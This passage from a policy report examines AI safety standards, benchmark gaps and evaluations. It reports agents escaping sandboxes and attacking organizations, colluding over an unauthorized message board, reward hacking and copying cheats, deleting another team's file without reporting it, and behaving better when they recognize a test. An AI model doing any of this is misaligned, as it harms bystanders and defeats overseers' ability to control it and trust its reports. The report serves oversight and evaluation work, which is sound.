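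The standard also changes every quarter to keep up with new threats. This makes outdated controls less likely, but certificates from different months may be based on slightly different requirements, so a customer has to check the version.

### Models that cause harm while companies are testing them

The Chinese standard applies to public services, and AIUC-1 certifies agents for use by businesses. Two incidents in 2026 happened at an earlier stage, during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations.

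The European Commission's AI Office has sent both companies formal requests for information about these incidents, having judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One subject was whether the companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

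As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

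The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover tests like these. But people familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The code of practice fits the broader reading better. Companies that follow it must manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and continue development only if the risks are acceptable. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. However, the code requires a full risk assessment only before release and after certain changes, with lighter tests during development. It is also voluntary, and it can't extend the law to activities that the Act exempts.

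This gap matters more as tests improve. The code's testers need realistic tools, a version of the model with few safeguards, and techniques that bring out its full abilities. A model that escapes under those conditions could do a lot of damage. To reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems, the code calls for "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software.) But even a badly configured virtual machine is technically a sandbox. A stronger control would require the company to hire skilled outsiders to try to break out of the test environment before a capable model is put inside.

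## What tests of capable models show that catalogs miss

A standard can require tests, but the developer still has to find suitable ones. The easiest to find are public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks cover the model capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice lists as possible sources of risk. The benchmarks had many questions about false answers and bias, but none about several abilities that would help a model escape human control.

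### How 194,955 questions missed a whole risk

The team chose five benchmarks that seemed likely to be relevant to the code from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documentation. It added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions would do better. It left out benchmarks that only measure coding or mathematics.

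The researchers then took 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the code (the final version has one more of each) and asked which one or more of them each question tested. Experts labeled 597 questions, and three language models labeled the same ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so they used it to label all 194,955 questions.

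| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
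| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The last column averages the six benchmarks' percentages, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA count as much as the 115,700 in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The full column adds up to more than 100% because many questions have several labels.

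The large numbers make testing look more extensive than it is. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. The MMLU total is also about eight times the roughly 14,000 questions in the actual test, presumably because it includes practice and training questions.

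The 12.4% for harmful use is even more doubtful. It comes almost entirely from Humanity's Last Exam, where 1,852 questions got that label and the same number got the hallucination label. Three-quarters of a set of difficult academic questions are very unlikely to test whether a model uses its abilities harmfully. Gemini more likely attached the same few labels to most of the set.

Prandi and colleagues also group the categories under the code's four main risks, and report that 88.2% of the questions cover harmful manipulation. That figure is the sum for hallucination, bias and three other categories, so a question with two of those labels is counted twice. Only 0.3% of the questions are about the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. All but 31 of the 844 questions counted under loss of control are there because they concern misalignment with human intent, and most of these misalignment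 questions test knowledge of ethical theories.

The zeros are more believable, because a multiple-choice exam can hardly test whether a model hides its actions from a supervisor. The hand-labeled sample can't confirm them, though. If there were 100 questions on evading oversight, a sample of 597 would probably include none.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. According to the paper's table, OpenAI and Anthropic also used SecureBio, a biosecurity test that the team didn't include. Developers also commission private tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these private tests but say they aren't part of any standardized public record.

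Even so, the study is useful evidence on granularity. A benchmark question is about as narrow as a test can be, yet nearly 200,000 of them left five of the 22 categories empty. The researchers found these gaps by using a short list of broad categories. A developer who started from that list would at least notice that they had no test of self-replication.

Evening out the percentages would be a poor remedy, because one realistic test of whether an agent copies itself to another server might be more useful than a thousand exam questions on the subject, even though it would make up only 0.0005% of the collection.

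### Tests that have appeared since

Researchers have since begun to develop tests for the empty categories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses escape scenarios to test for self-replication. It also examines how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, to assess the risk of uncontrolled AI research.

Other tests measure reward hacking, in which a model passes the checks on a task without achieving the task's purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some tasks are chained together to imitate longer jobs.

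*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about the shortcut, to see whether a warning can stop cheating that it doesn't describe. This is similar to asking whether a control can protect against a fault its writers didn't foresee.

Collusion between AI systems, another empty category in August 2025, became a practical problem within a year. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of them apart, but they found a way to use a shared message board without permission and posted over 70,000 messages.

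*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads in groups of AI agents, covering 20,111 agents and six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

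Tests of one agent at a time miss this effect. A control that requires a company to detect cheating and reject the result wouldn't prevent it, because the company could comply and still leave the rejected work where other agents can read it.

### One company, very different models

The testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which Gray Swan files under loss of control. That benchmark has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which its agent cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

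The share of runs in which a model cheated ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Google may have improved its methods between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Neon, but that is a less likely explanation for the gap between Neon and Hydrogen, because Gray Swan's reports on them are dated only six days apart.

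Models developed under one company's procedures can apparently behave very differently. This is not a finding about ISO/IEC 42001, however, because Gray Swan's results don't establish whether either Google model was developed under a certified system. A certificate applies to a scope that the organization defines, such as a cloud service or a single department. If one certificate did cover both models, it would be equally valid for the one at 8.0% and the one at 62.8%, because it certifies the processes behind them. A customer should check what the scope includes and then look for tests of the particular model.

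A result control could distinguish the two models. If a standard allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, Neon would pass and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail. Closer cases would be harder to decide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above or below a 5% limit.

The score also treats all cheating alike. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and did not report it. This is much worse than skipping a check on its own work, but either would count as one run with cheating.

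A different test can reverse the ranking. Google's newest models are among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, so a standard that required only one of these tests would favor different developers depending on which test it required.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which stops developers from training on them but makes them harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

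### A hacking test that revealed something else

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as was then normal for its tests, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

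UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, while the other models together did so in one of 79.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody suffered real-world harm.

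The test was meant to measure skill, not whether a model would attack bystanders while pursuing its goal. The table gives a rough judgment of whether controls from the earlier catalogs would have led to the same discovery.

| Control | How specific it is | What it would probably have required |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | Open | Whatever tests the developer chose |
| NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.6 | Names some safety measures but no scenarios | Regular safety evaluation of some kind |
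| AI Controls Matrix, AIS-11 | Open | Limits on what an agent can reach, but not necessarily a trial of how it behaves |
| EU code, evaluation of cyberattack risk | Exact about how to test | A similar hacking test, with few safeguards |
| China's content tests | Exact about topics and pass marks | Nothing similar, because they judge what a model writes |

The EU code comes closest, but it would have required the hacking test for a different reason. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model found the protected data could have missed the attack on the software project. A control that was broad in subject but exact about procedure could deal with this, even if nobody had predicted the behavior. It would require evaluators to search the full record of every test run, whatever the test's purpose, for actions outside the task's limits.

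A control would also have to require enough runs. If each run of Mythos 5 independently had a 21% chance of showing the behavior, a single run would usually have missed it, but the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs would have been about 90%.

Searches of test records can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by another partner. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It noticed only in August, while preparing material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan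 flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The July incident also shows why written questions are a poor substitute for watching a model act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It would probably also have answered correctly if a written test had asked whether such an attack is wrong. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

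The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model believes nothing in the test is real.

### Requiring an argument instead of a list

Another approach is to make the developer argue in writing that its model is safe enough and have outsiders judge the argument. Engineers call this written argument a safety case. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a version for high-risk AI in which a regulator names categories of risk and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer must then show that its activities stay below every limit.

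Their example table has eight categories. The limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000, and the limit for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for is 1 in 1,000. They compare these limits to nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Unlike the nuclear limit, the sample limits for AI don't specify a period of time. A regulator would have to add one and decide whether each limit applies to a single model or to everything a company does.

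A list of eight claims is much coarser than Annex A's 38 controls, but the claims would be harder to satisfy trivially because the developer bears the burden of proof. Under A.6.2.4, an auditor needs a reason to reject the two-page test file from the earlier example, which has only one question-answering benchmark. In a safety case, the company would have to explain how a good score on that benchmark shows that the model won't help with a cyberattack, and it has no such explanation.

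Wasil and colleagues describe technical evidence about the model's behavior, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. They also describe evidence about the organization, such as its security and readiness for emergencies.

One of their proposals would test whether a developer's tools can detect deceptive models. Reviewers could prepare 100 models, an undisclosed number of which would disregard instructions when they infer that they aren't being watched closely. All 100 would behave identically on the chosen inputs, and the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internals. A developer that failed couldn't reasonably cite the same tools as proof that its own model was honest.

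Behavioral tests alone can't support limits this strict. Even for a failure that could happen in any conversation, a tester would need about 300,000 random conversations without that failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe by counting how often it happens, so the developer has to reason about what would need to go wrong and how likely each step is.

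### What such an argument depends on

A safety case can rest on a reason that a catalog has no entry for. For example, a developer might argue that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because the model isn't capable enough, and present its safeguards and training as weaker evidence.

An auditor with a catalog could confirm that the safeguards exist and that the training took place. Customers would see two passes, but they wouldn't learn that the low risk depends mostly on something that isn't a control and may disappear as models improve. A three-year certificate would be a poor fit for the argument that the risk is low. It would be better to state which new capabilities would invalidate that argument and require a new review when a model gets close to them.

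The quality of a safety case, however, depends on who reviews it, because the developer chooses the steps of the argument. If the developer overlooks a way for the model to cause harm, the document may still read well, and the reviewer has to notice the omission unaided. In a catalog, an item that nobody addressed has a blank beside it. To show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer, two teams could review the same safety case independently, as the nursing-home raters did.

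A reviewer who sees only the published argument can't tell what the developer left out. Requesting the underlying records can also help the developer. For example, Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident while preparing material for METR.

That access usually depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement for METR's review of those incidents, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but a regulator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to rely on that intention.

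### What the tests can miss

Safety cases also have the weaknesses of the tests they cite. In its own study of cheating, UK AISI used a language model to review other models' behavior. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases. NIST similarly warns that its counts show what its tool detected, not the true rate for any model. If a tool catches half of all cheating, a model that cheats in 10% of runs will appear to cheat in 5%.

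The choice of testers can matter just as much. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models, and only 1,179 of them succeeded at least once. A company that had hired one of the other 3,329 could truthfully report that its tester found no way past the safeguards. A requirement to use outside testers is therefore weak unless it also covers their skill, perhaps as shown by their record against other models.

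Models may also recognize that they are in a test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. If it was training, the improvement should carry over to ordinary work, but it might not if the models were reacting to the test. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help settle this, provided evaluators can build them without connecting them to the open internet.
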